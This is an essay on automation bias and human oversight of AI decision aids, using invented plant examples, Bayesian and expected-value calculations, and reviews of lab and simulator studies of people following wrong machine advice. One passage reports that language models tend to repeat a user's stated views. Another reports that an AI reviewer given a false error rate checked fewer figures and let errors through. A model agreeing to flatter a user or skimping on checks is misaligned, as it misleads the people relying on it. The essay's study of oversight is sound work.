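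Complacency and automation bias often occur together, but complacency is about how often someone checks, while automation bias is about what she relies on when she judges. Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors: people may not look for other information, or they may see it and discount it. An operator who reads a low inlet pressure and decides that the AI must be right anyway has checked, so she isn't complacent, but she is giving its output too much weight.

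*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, attributes automation bias to technical design and organisations as well as to users. A plant that grades its operators on speed could produce this bias even in careful people.

Justified trust can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the AI has been wrong once in ten thousand alarms, and walking to the inlet gauge to check it takes several of the reactor's ten minutes. An operator who skips the check may be making a sensible choice, even though she will make a mistake on the night the strainer blocks. Her error alone can't show whether she was complacent. To judge that, someone has to quantify the AI's error rate, the time the check takes and the harm from a miss.

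Experiments that count every acceptance of wrong advice as bias will therefore overstate the bias. Skitka's students are a fairly clear case of bias, because accurate gauges were on the same screen. But they were steering with a joystick throughout, so even a glance at the gauges took some attention away from steering.

### What a machine's judgement can add

Suppose someone now connects the inlet gauge. The AI reads all four gauges at once and reports "blocked strainer" while the veteran is reaching for the standby switch. The AI's cue is better than hers because it takes the inlet pressure into account.

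Machines can also be more consistent than people, as Goldberg's models were more consistent than the clinicians they modelled. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) attributes some of AI's benefit to fewer lapses of judgement and more consistent decisions.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles alone, then saw the answer of an AI they knew to be right about 76% of the time, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose once they saw the answer and did not improve further with the explanation, but their confidence rose only with the explanation.

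This doesn't necessarily count against Rasmussen and Goodstein's wish to give operators more than a bare result. They were asking for something closer to a statement of the conditions under which an answer would be wrong than to an explanation of why it is right. The people in the experiment had also committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, which supervisors often don't do.

A machine's judgement can also interrupt a wrong habit. Rasmussen and Goodstein saw much merit in making experienced operators reason more, but thought operators must first realise that a hasty response is risky. A machine judgement that contradicts an operator's own could raise enough doubt to start that reasoning. For this to work, the operator must already have formed a view. If the message appears before she has looked at the panel, it will replace her judgement instead of testing it.

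Automation can also free people to think, though Bainbridge found the evidence mixed. In one study she cites, pilots using an autopilot reported more planning during aircraft emergencies but shallower planning in abnormal environmental conditions. In another, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. An aid may therefore save effort only if people accept some of its output unchecked. Doing so also lets mistakes through, so a designer can't expect to remove all of the risk without losing some of the saved effort.

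Even a supervisor who checks may not know what to do when she disagrees. Bainbridge pointed out that if a computer decides faster than a person and takes more into account, nobody can follow its reasoning in real time, so the supervisor can only judge whether the decision looks acceptable. And if managers installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why her judgement should prevail over the computer's.

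### Instruments as supplied judgements

An engineer might object that none of this is new, because every instrument already supplies a judgement. A flow meter converts a physical effect into a number, and the low-flow alarm adds a threshold that a designer chose. Van Paassen and colleagues treat sensing, filtering and alarm thresholds as the machine's equivalent of how people turn raw sensation into recognisable features. The engineer would therefore see an AI diagnosis as one more instrument and ask only how accurate it is.

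The objection is right that there is no sharp line. A low-flow alarm supplies the judgement that somebody needs to act, and Bainbridge already asked who would notice if the alarm system stopped working properly. Long before AI arrived, operators also dismissed true readings, which shows that they found it hard to know when to believe an instrument.

Besides accuracy, it matters that a diagnosis identifies the cause of a reading, which an operator with only gauges has to work out herself. Gauges also tend to fail separately, so she can check one against the others. If the flow meter sticks, for example, the outlet pressure and motor current still respond normally.

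The AI has already combined the flow, outlet pressure and motor current readings into its diagnosis of "pump failure". If the operator tests the diagnosis against those three readings, she will find that they all agree with it, because they are the readings that misled the AI. This feels like a check but tells her almost nothing new. Only the fourth reading, from the inlet gauge, offers an independent check.

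Operators also learn how their instruments fail. A meter can stick, drift or read zero when it loses power. But a learned model's wrong diagnoses may look exactly like its right ones. Designers could make the wrong ones easier to recognize by showing which readings a diagnosis used. If the message read "pump failure, inlet pressure not included", the operator would at least know which gauge to check.

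## Calculating when it is safe to skip the check

An operator who knows which gauge the AI left out still has to decide whether walking over to read it is worth the time. Researchers have formulas for weighing the AI's error rate, the quality of the operator's check and the harm from a mistake. The plant figures used here are invented to illustrate the reasoning and don't describe how real machines or operators perform.

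### A person and a detector watching one process

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, describes how any person or device tells a signal from noise. In a plant, the signal might be a faulty pump and the noise the normal variation among healthy pumps. Readings from faulty and healthy pumps overlap, so a detector needs a threshold, a level above which it treats a reading as a fault. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms. To reduce both missed faults and false alarms, the detector needs more sensitivity, which is the distance between the average faulty reading and the average healthy one, measured in standard deviations.

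The best threshold depends on how common faults are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula, which in words is:

required strength of evidence = (chance of no fault ÷ chance of a fault) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely a reading is with a fault than without one. A fault is more likely when a machine raises an alarm, so the person watching should then accept weaker evidence of her own, and she should demand stronger evidence when the machine stays silent. In Meyer and Kuchar's example, the person and the machine each have a sensitivity of 1, and a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm. The person's best threshold is −0.69 when she works alone, −1.32 after an alarm and 0.31 after silence, measured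 in standard deviations from the midpoint between the average reading with a fault and the average reading without one. If she keeps the same threshold in every case, she loses some of the benefit of the machine's information.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, applied the theory to a person and an automated alarm whose information partly overlaps. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold for the best detection and false alarm rates from the alarm alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not best for the alarm and the person together, and that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the person's workload.

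Even when a person responds perfectly to an alarm, combining their judgements may add little. For a person with a sensitivity of 1, Meyer and Kuchar calculated that an aid with a sensitivity of 0.5 raises the best joint sensitivity to only about 1.08. An equally good aid raises it to about 1.3. With an aid of sensitivity 2, the joint figure is about 2.06, barely better than the aid alone. Some information is lost because the alarm gives only a yes or no. If the equally good aid provided its full reading, the pair could reach 1.41, which is an argument for showing operators a risk score rather than just an alarm.

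These are upper limits because they assume the person gives the aid exactly the right weight. She can do worse than she would alone if she trusts a weak aid too much, and the pair can do worse than the aid alone if she trusts a strong aid too little. In the experiments Meyer and Kuchar reviewed, people tended to give good aids too little weight and worthless ones too much.

### Compliance and reliance

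In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), the industrial engineer Joachim Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action while it is silent. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

An operator should know what share of alarms are genuine before complying with them, and how often faults occur without an alarm before relying on silence. A system's alarms can be trustworthy even when its silence is not, and vice versa.

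Designers often have to trade misses against false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, explain that designers typically choose a low alarm threshold because they consider a miss worse than a false alarm. Operators can then trust silence more, but they may respond late to alarms or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The problem is worse when the events being detected are rare. In some air traffic control systems that predict conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false.

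### From a flag to a fault

Suppose the invented plant has a machine that screens pumps for developing faults, which are present in 2% of screenings. The machine flags 90% of the faulty pumps and 5% of the healthy ones. The expected results for 10,000 screenings are as follows.

| Group of pumps | Faulty | Healthy | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pumps screened | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 0.2% |
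| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Flagged, then confirmed by an independent check | 144 | 49 | 75% |
| Flagged, then confirmed by a check swayed by the flag | 171 | 245 | 41% |

Only about 27% of flagged pumps are faulty, because healthy pumps are so much more common that wrongly flagging 5% of them produces more false flags than true ones. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting pumps. It multiplies the odds of a fault by how many times as often the evidence appears with a fault as without one. The odds start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. A flag is 18 times as common among faulty pumps (90% against 5%), so the odds become 18 to 49, which is a probability of about 27%.

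A technician then measures the pump's vibration by hand, without knowing what the machine reported. She judges 80% of faulty pumps and 10% of healthy ones to be faulty, whether or not the machine flagged them. If she judges this pump faulty, the odds of a fault rise eightfold, to 144 to 49, or a probability of about 75%.

Suppose instead that she knows about the flag and treats ambiguous vibrations as signs of a fault. She confirms the flag on 95% of the faulty pumps and 50% of the healthy ones. Her confirmation multiplies the odds of a fault by only 1.9, which raises the probability to about 41%. Someone who saw only her signature under the machine's report could not tell which kind of check she had made.

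Some of this leniency is justified, because the best threshold falls after a flag. The swayed technician also misses only 9 of the flagged faults, compared with 36 before. But assuming the usual bell-shaped distributions, if she had just lowered her threshold, she could have confirmed 95% of the faulty pumps and only about 32% of the healthy ones. She confirms 50% of the healthy ones, so she has also become worse at telling the two apart.

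A person checking the machine can also repeat its mistake without being influenced by anyone. If the machine and the technician both rely on the same faulty vibration sensor, they will tend to misjudge the same pumps. In the extreme case, she confirms every flag, true or false, so her check leaves the probability of a fault at 27%. Meyer and Kuchar assumed that, for a given true state, the person's information is uncorrelated with the aid's. They acknowledge that the two are often correlated in practice, which makes the real benefit of combining them smaller than they calculated.

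### What a check is worth

A check also costs time. A simple rule is to check when:

probability of an error × chance of catching it × loss it would cause > cost of the check

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* uses similar expected-value reasoning to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Here the question is whether a person should check a diagnosis the machine has already made.

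Suppose that when the AI in the invented plant misdiagnoses a cooling alarm, acting on the diagnosis causes a loss of 1,000. Suppose also that a check catches 80% of wrong diagnoses and costs 5, in the same units as the loss.

| How often the AI is wrong | Expected gain from checking | Cost of checking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 4 | 5 | Skip |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 5 | Check |
| 1 in 5, in unusual conditions | 160 | 5 | Check |

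The break-even point is one error in 160. The same rule can justify relying on the screening machine. Among the pumps it did not flag, about one in 467 is faulty. With the same loss, catch rate and cost, checking one of these pumps would gain only 1.7, less than the check costs, so it would be sensible to skip the check.

The rule leaves out false disputes, where the check leads someone to reject a correct diagnosis. When one diagnosis in 100 is wrong, checking has a net gain of 3. If the check wrongly rejects 10% of correct diagnoses, and each false dispute causes a loss of more than about 30, checking does more harm than good. This omission is a serious limitation in a control room where resolving a dispute takes several of the ten minutes before the reactor overheats.

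### Safe on average, unsafe when it matters

Suppose the AI makes 10,000 diagnoses and gets 50 of them wrong, which is one in 200. Only 100 of the diagnoses occur in unusual conditions, but those include 20 of the errors. The other 30 errors are spread over 9,900 ordinary cases.

| Policy | Cost of checks | Loss from remaining errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
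| Always check | 50,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Check only in unusual conditions | 500 | 34,000 | 34,500 |

If the operator has to treat every case alike, she should never check. This policy is reasonable on average, but it skips the check in the unusual cases, where a check is worth 32 times its cost. If she can recognise those cases and check only them, she does much better than by always checking or never checking.

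She doesn't need to recognise the unusual cases perfectly. Suppose some cue, such as recent maintenance on the pump, appears in half of them and in 5% of the ordinary cases. If she checks whenever she sees the cue, the total comes to about 43,500. Checking the same number of cases at random would cost more than it saved.

On the night the strainer blocks, however, the AI's message and its three readings look the same as they would for a failed pump, so the operator has no such cue. Giving her one would help more than telling her to be more careful.

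The gain of 160 also depends on the check still catching 80% of the errors in the unusual cases. If the operator compares the diagnosis with the three readings that misled the AI, she may catch almost none of them. Checking isn't worthwhile if she catches fewer than 2.5% of the errors, even when one diagnosis in five is wrong. Reading the inlet gauge could be well worth it in the same conditions.

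### Finding out how often the machine is wrong

These calculations require an error rate, which operators seldom have. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to combine AI reports with human labels, and initially assumes that the AI's error rates are known. It acknowledges that in practice someone generally has to estimate them from cases with both an AI report and a human-verified answer. It also treats the human's answer as the truth, though that answer may be wrong if the AI's report swayed the person checking it.

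In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculates how many such cases justify not checking. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below some level, a worker needs roughly three divided by that level in verified cases, all of them correct. The cooling AI's break-even point is one error in 160, so the worker would need about 480 verified correct diagnoses in a row.

Even this audit would reveal little about unusual conditions. If they make up 1% of cases, only about five of the 480 diagnoses would come from them. With an error rate of one in five, there is about a one in three chance that all five would be correct. The plant could pass the audit despite that error rate, so it would need to test unusual conditions separately.

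Lijo also lets the length of a check vary. In his main example, someone reviewing an AI's draft takes 5 minutes on average to find an error if there is one. Fixing it takes 10 minutes, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes later. Checking saves time on average when the AI's error rate exceeds 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that level, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, so an AI that is wrong ten times as often should be checked for about 11.5 minutes longer.

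As long as the AI's error rate is at least 0.85%, a reviewer who checks optimally lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%. Within that range, a better AI makes the work faster but not more accurate, because the reviewer spends less time checking.

In this model, suppose the AI is wrong in more than 8.5% of drafts and the reviewer thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is. She spends about 12 fewer minutes reviewing each draft, but loses about 33 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. If she underrates the AI by the same factor, she loses about 7 minutes.

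The exact numbers depend on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors, though he proves that overtrust never makes the work slower or better under any such assumption. He tested the model only on AI reviewers, and people may respond differently. When he told one AI reviewer that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

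### Whose loss, and whose skill

The calculation so far includes the whole loss of 1,000, regardless of who bears it. If the operator bears only half, then at one error in 100 her gain from checking is 4, and she will skip a check that the plant would want her to make, even though she has misjudged nothing.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) develop this idea into a full model in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A rational worker chooses whether to delegate a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, while her employer weighs the benefits and drawbacks differently. In this model, the employer can end up worse off with the AI even if the worker has no biases. A tiny difference in how well the worker detects errors can also switch her from checking to not checking. Gradual improvements in an AI might therefore cause oversight to drop suddenly.

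Disagreeing with a machine can also be risky for the supervisor personally. Meyer (2024) points out in *Doing AI* that someone overseeing a system that rarely fails will probably approve almost everything. If she overrides it and causes a failure, people will probably blame her, though following it can also turn out badly for her.

The rule also assumes a fixed chance of catching an error, although people get worse at checks they don't practise. If the operator's catch rate falls from 80% to 20%, the gain from checking at an error rate of one in 100 falls from 8 to 2, and the rule now favours skipping. Skipping can then cause the loss of skill that makes further skipping look sensible. A calculation that counts only the errors caught leaves out the value of checking as practice.

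Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model an organisation that foresees this loss and decides how much practice to pay for. A better automated checker makes human skill less valuable while the checker works, so the organisation invests less in that skill. In their numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors in normal operation but only 21.5% when the checker first fails. With a less informative checker, the figures are 86.8% and 75.0%. The gap narrows to 6 percentage points within ten periods because retraining starts at once. These figures come from the model, not from observed workers.

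Those ten periods do not help an operator who has only ten minutes. Gan and Gan calculate that the organisation with the best checker could raise its initial detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% by letting its staff's false alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%. It would have to be ready to investigate many more false alarms while the checker was unavailable.

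## Laboratory experiments on which step the machine supplies

Calculations like these depend on how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Experimenters have measured this by giving people the same task with different kinds of machine help, then making the machine fail. The most useful comparison is between a machine that stops early on the decision ladder, at a set of observations or a diagnosis, and one that goes on to name an action. If the theorists are right, the machine that names an action should help more when it is correct and do more harm when it is wrong.

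### Status information against a recommendation

Crocoll and Coury (1990) asked people to identify and engage targets in an air-defence task. Some got status information about a target, while others got a recommendation about what it was. Both aids were imperfect. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, report that errors in the aid did more harm to the people who got recommendations. Those who got status information still had to reach a conclusion themselves.

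Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a more realistic simulation, in which people looked at a battlefield map, picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to engage it. The researchers compared four aids:

- an unranked list of possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them
- the full list of pairings in order of priority
- the top three pairings
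- the single best pairing.

They classed the first as information automation and the others as decision automation. The aid was right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other.

When the aids were right, people chose more accurately, and more specific advice helped more. The ranked advice also made them significantly faster. When the aids were wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of ranked advice but not with the unranked list.

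Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo attribute this to what the person still has to do. With an unranked list, the person weighs the options and can see the raw data. With a ranking, the person may stop weighing the options and stop looking for ones the machine left out. Another possible explanation is that an unranked list cannot put the wrong target at the top, so the two kinds of aid may not have been equally capable of misleading people. Designers can use the result under either explanation, since withholding a conclusion is one way to avoid supplying a wrong one. But the second explanation makes it less clear evidence that people check information more carefully than they check recommendations.

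Wrong advice did more damage when the aid was right 80% of the time than when it was right 60% of the time, presumably because people relied more on the more accurate aid. This isn't a reason to prefer the less accurate one, because an aid that is right 80% of the time is worth having on average unless a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as a right one does good. For an aid that is right 60% of the time, the limit is one and a half times as much.

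### Silence and wrong instructions

In the flying task that Skitka gave to 80 students, the aid's messages both announced an event and gave the response to make, so the aid supplied nearly every step at once. The experiment compared this aid only with no aid, so it can't show which supplied step did the harm. It does distinguish between two kinds of machine failure. Students often missed events that the aid failed to announce, and they followed its wrong instructions even more often.

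Students with the aid varied widely in how often they followed its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none of them, while 23% followed all six. Skitka had no comparison group for these errors, because a student without an aid has no wrong instruction to follow. Some of the errors might have been slips that unaided students would also make, though unaided students made very few mistakes on the events for which the aid gave no instruction.

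Students with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the task just as difficult, which suggests that they weren't using it to free their attention for steering. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer. Their doubt may have made them check, or checking may have shown them more of its mistakes.

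Skitka then ran a similar experiment with 144 students, all of whom had the aid and worked alone or in pairs. On average, they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. These errors were somewhat less common than in the first experiment, but they were clearly not limited to its participants.

### A simulated life-support system

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) came closer to isolating the step the machine supplied. In the experiment, 56 engineering students learned to supervise a space capsule's simulated life-support system. The system normally ran by itself, but valves, sensors and a mixer could fail. When an alarm sounded, the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the one-minute repair. Throughout, students also logged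 carbon dioxide readings every minute and clicked on an icon whenever it appeared.

Fourteen students worked without help, and three other groups of 14 each used a different aid. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, but the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried them out once the student confirmed. To check a diagnosis, students had to click to open particular readings, which let the researchers record which ones each student looked at. The researchers warned students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check the diagnosis before ordering a repair.

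The aid was right about 18 faults in a row, over some two hours. Then it misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

| What the machine supplied | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right | Average time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
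| Diagnosis, list of actions and execution | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

When the aids were right, students who had them identified nearly every fault correctly, compared with 91% for students without them. When the aid was wrong, 18 of the 42 aided students followed it. The fault wasn't especially hard to diagnose, since only one of the 14 unaided students got it wrong.

Across the 18 successes and the one failure, the aided students still got more diagnoses right, about 98% compared with 91% without the aid. If people always followed wrong diagnoses at this rate, an aid that was right at least about four times in five would increase the number of correct diagnoses.

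The students with the most automated aid accepted its diagnosis more quickly, even though the other students saw the same diagnosis. They also skipped more of the checking when a fault was complex. To confirm some diagnoses, students had to change something in the system and watch what happened. Those who never had to carry out repairs tended to skip these changes, though they still opened the readings. Automating a later step can therefore affect how carefully people treat what the machine supplied at an earlier one.

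Earlier work on essentially the same task had found the opposite. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) in which the most automated aid acted by itself unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time. People with that aid spent longer checking diagnoses and coped better when the automation failed. They gained nothing by hurrying, since the aid always waited for the full interval. In the later experiment, a student who confirmed quickly started the repair sooner. How much of the task the machine does may matter less than whether checking its work causes a delay.

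In the last part of the experiment, the students worked without the aids. Those who had used them earlier diagnosed faults at least as well as before, and faster, so two hours of supplied diagnoses had not stopped them from learning. Most had been checking the diagnoses, which presumably gave them practice. But those whose aid had carried out the repairs became slightly worse at stabilising the system by hand, while the others improved. This fits Bainbridge's argument that people keep only the skills they use, and suggests that they also use their diagnostic skill when they check a diagnosis.

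### Looking at the contradiction and missing it

Click records showed that 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading needed to see that it was wrong. The other seven had left out part of the check, so incomplete checking could explain at most seven of the errors.

The students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, and ran a second experiment to find out.

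This time, 88 engineering students all used the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's final diagnosis, which was wrong, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked which readings the student had checked and what those readings had shown. Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not fully checked it. The other five had, but only one of them could correctly report the contradictory readings, and he could give no clear reason for following the aid.

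The remaining four could not correctly recall what they had opened. Three of them said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which is what they would have seen if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. Among the 77 students who caught the mistake, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked.

These numbers are very small, and a question asked afterwards can't fully distinguish failing to notice a reading from misremembering it. A student could have briefly noticed the low flow and later misremembered it to fit the diagnosis. But the unchanged reading times in the first experiment don't depend on memory, so they make the researchers' explanation more likely.

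On the ladder, these students made the observation, but its result did not replace the state of knowledge that the machine had already supplied. This is a problem for any organisation that uses records of checking as evidence of safety. A log showing that an operator opened the inlet pressure reading would look the same whether or not she had taken in the number. If she had not, her conclusion would still depend on the machine, even though she had opened an independent source of data.

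The second experiment also varied the aid's record before its final failure. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had seen it fail once at the start. After that early failure, students' trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and even then they kept checking nearly everything. Whether the aid had been right five or 20 times before the final failure made no clear difference.

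In two earlier studies with this kind of task, which Manzey and colleagues summarise, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so these experiments do not give a general rate of automation bias. Most of the participants who made the error had not checked the diagnosis properly.

### The proposed boundary between analysis and action

Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, pooled experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As the degree rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses seemed most likely when the automation went from analysing information to selecting an action.

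This rule is attractive to designers because it suggests that a machine can interpret data quite freely as long as a person chooses what to do. The battlefield experiment fits the rule well. The rule is also plausible in terms of the ladder, because a person who receives only an analysis still has to predict consequences and weigh them against her goals, and may notice that something doesn't fit.

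The life-support experiment fits less well. Adding a list of actions to the diagnosis crossed the boundary, but students did not follow wrong diagnoses significantly more often. The loss of manual skill appeared one step later, when the machine began to carry out the actions. Manzey and colleagues suggest the aid with the list of actions as a reasonable compromise, although it lies on the supposedly riskier side of the boundary. But each group had only 14 students, so one person's answer moves the result by seven percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

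Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what researchers call analysis. The information aid in the battlefield task only listed facts, while the aid classed as analysis in the life-support task gave a specific diagnosis. Like that diagnosis, Crocoll and Coury's recommendation was a judgement about what something was, in their case a target, yet Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo count it as decision automation. These experiments seem to agree better if the important distinction is between giving people evidence and giving them a conclusion, whether about the state of the system or about what to do.

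That reading also fits the example of the invented plant. "Pump failure" is formally an analysis, but for an operator who always responds to a failed pump by starting the standby, it also determines what she does. A diagnosis with several possible responses would leave her more to think about. The boundary may therefore depend on the operator's existing shortcuts as well as on the machine. However, some studies of licensed plant operators have not found the predicted trade-off.

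### Judging a model by its agreement with oneself

In most of these experiments, people could check whether the machine was right by looking at other readings. Users of machine-learning models often can't, and may wait months for the outcome or never learn it. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people in this position used agreement as a shortcut, relying more on a model if it agreed with them on cases where they felt confident. The effect of agreement changed once people learned how well the model performed overall, and it also depended on how confident they were when they disagreed with the model.

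The shortcut can be a reasonable one. Suppose a person and a model answer yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. If she is right a proportion *p* of the time and the model a proportion *q*, they will agree on this share of questions:

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

A person who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate model on 82% of questions and with a 70% accurate one on 66%, a difference large enough to notice. If she is right only 60% of the time, the figures are 58% and 54%, and she will have trouble telling the models apart. Judging models by the cases she feels confident about therefore works if people are more accurate when they are more confident, but Kahneman's experience with officer candidates suggests they may not be.

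It fails more seriously when the person and the model miss the same faults. Suppose 95 of the invented plant's next 100 cooling alarms come from failed pumps and five from blocked strainers, and the veteran diagnoses a failed pump every time. She compares the AI that lacks the inlet gauge with an improved version that has it and is always right.

| AI | Correct diagnoses, of 100 | Agreement with the veteran, of 100 |
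|---|---|---|
| Without the inlet gauge | 95 | 100 |
| With the inlet gauge | 100 | 95 |

A supervisor who never learns the true causes will prefer the worse of two machines, because the only cases in which she could learn something from the better one are those that count against it.

*Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making* (Eigner and Händler, 2024), a review of research on decisions made with language models, lists repeating a user's stated views among the models' known faults. If an operator types that she suspects the pump and the model agrees, it may only be repeating her opinion. She could get better evidence by asking for its diagnosis before giving her own.

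### From fixed aids to current AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled many experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks showed greater gains. Combinations tended to gain when the person alone was better than the AI, and to lose when the AI was better.

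The averages are now mainly of historical interest because the systems in those experiments are years older than current models, but the method of comparison is still useful. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that a person and an aid with independent information can always do at least slightly better together than the better one alone, so a combination that does worse is wasting information. But the comparison with the supervisor alone may matter more for a plant that must have a supervisor on duty, and the early systems generally helped by that measure.

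A current language model can also supply almost any step. Eigner and Händler divide decisions into understanding the problem, designing alternatives and choosing among them, and describe how a model could help at each stage. It might clarify a vague problem and summarise documents, propose alternatives, and then compare them against criteria. A model can do all of this in one reply, so an operator who asks only for a summary of the alarms may also get a diagnosis and a suggested action. The aids that the older experiments kept separate may therefore be combined in practice.

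Newer experiments have begun to compare recommendations with other kinds of help. The 2026 logic-puzzle experiment described earlier separated an AI's answer from its explanation, but participants saw the answer first, whereas a supervisor sees an intermediate result before she has decided anything. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) is closer to the supervisor's situation. It studied 32 professional pilots, who were faster when continuous support for their own reasoning came with recommendations.

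A sharper test would use one model, one set of cases and one underlying error, and vary only the step at which the machine's output stops. In the invented plant, the AI could use the same three gauges to display "low pressure rise across the pump", "pump failure" or "start standby pump". All three messages would leave out the inlet pressure, but only the second and third would be wrong when the strainer blocked. Researchers could then see how much of the harm comes from the conclusion and how much from the instruction, without giving one group a machine that had less opportunity to mislead.

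### Students, short sessions and staged failures

The participants in these experiments were students, who had no established working habits for the machine to change. Manzey and colleagues trained theirs in a session of four and a half hours and tested what they knew, which is far more preparation than most laboratory tasks involve. But training of that length cannot replace the experience of an operator who has spent 20 years recognising failing pumps from three readings. Such an operator might catch mistakes that a student would miss, or might trust a familiar pattern that a student would stop to examine.

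The sessions were also too short to show much loss of skill. Manzey and colleagues point out that reliance and loss of skill develop over months and years in real work, and that their experiments may underestimate how hard it is to go back to manual control.

The experiments made their aids fail far more often than a good industrial system should. Skitka's aid failed on 12 of 100 events, and the battlefield aids gave wrong advice 20% or 40% of the time. Even the life-support aid failed on one of 19 faults, more than eight times the break-even rate of one in 160 calculated for the cooling AI. Frequent failures give people a reason to stay alert, so the experiments may overstate how often someone would check a machine that had been right for a year. But when failures are that rare, skipping the check may be the right decision.

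These experiments also made it unusually easy for participants to know what to believe. Skitka told her students that their gauges were always right, and the readings in the life-support task unequivocally contradicted the wrong diagnosis. The power-station operator with the faulty frequency meter could not be sure that her instruments were right. When instruments can also fail, an operator who finds a contradiction still has to decide whether the instrument or the machine is wrong, and these experiments provide little evidence about how she would decide.

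## Simulator studies with pilots, controllers and plant operators

Unlike students, professionals come to a simulator with habits formed over years of watching real aircraft or plants. Those habits might help them notice a machine's mistakes, or might make them quicker to accept an answer that looks familiar. Researchers have seldom tested which. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used to support the proposed boundary between analysis and action included anyone other than students.

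### A false fire message

*Automation bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes simulated flights by pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which show most of their information on computer screens. The automation sometimes missed a problem or reported one that didn't exist. In one event, a message falsely announced an engine fire. Pilots usually respond to an engine fire by shutting the engine down, so a pilot who relied on the message alone could shut down a working engine.

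Professional experience did not protect the pilots from errors of this kind. The researchers made some pilots more accountable for their performance, but this did not significantly reduce the errors. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they performed and how they used the automation were significantly more likely to check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors.

The researchers found the link between feeling accountable and checking only when they searched the results afterwards. Feeling accountable may not make people check more, since careful pilots may simply do both. Skitka found a similar link among her students. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* also describes the link in students and in commercial pilots, but its pilot experiment is so similar to the 1998 one that it may not be separate evidence. Employers probably can't get operators to check more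 just by telling them they are accountable.

Mosier and colleagues also report that when the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that they would have expected but that had not been present. For example, a pilot who believed the fire message might recall a second warning that a real fire would have set off. Similarly, three students in the life-support experiment reported a normal nitrogen flow when it was much lower. Three students are too few to show much by themselves, but the pilots' false memories make it more likely that the effect is real.

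In these cases the supplied judgement seems to have produced the observations, or at least the memory of them, instead of resulting from them. An investigator therefore can't rely on a pilot's honest statement that she cross-checked a message and found that everything agreed.

### Why good pilots' shortcuts can fail on a screen

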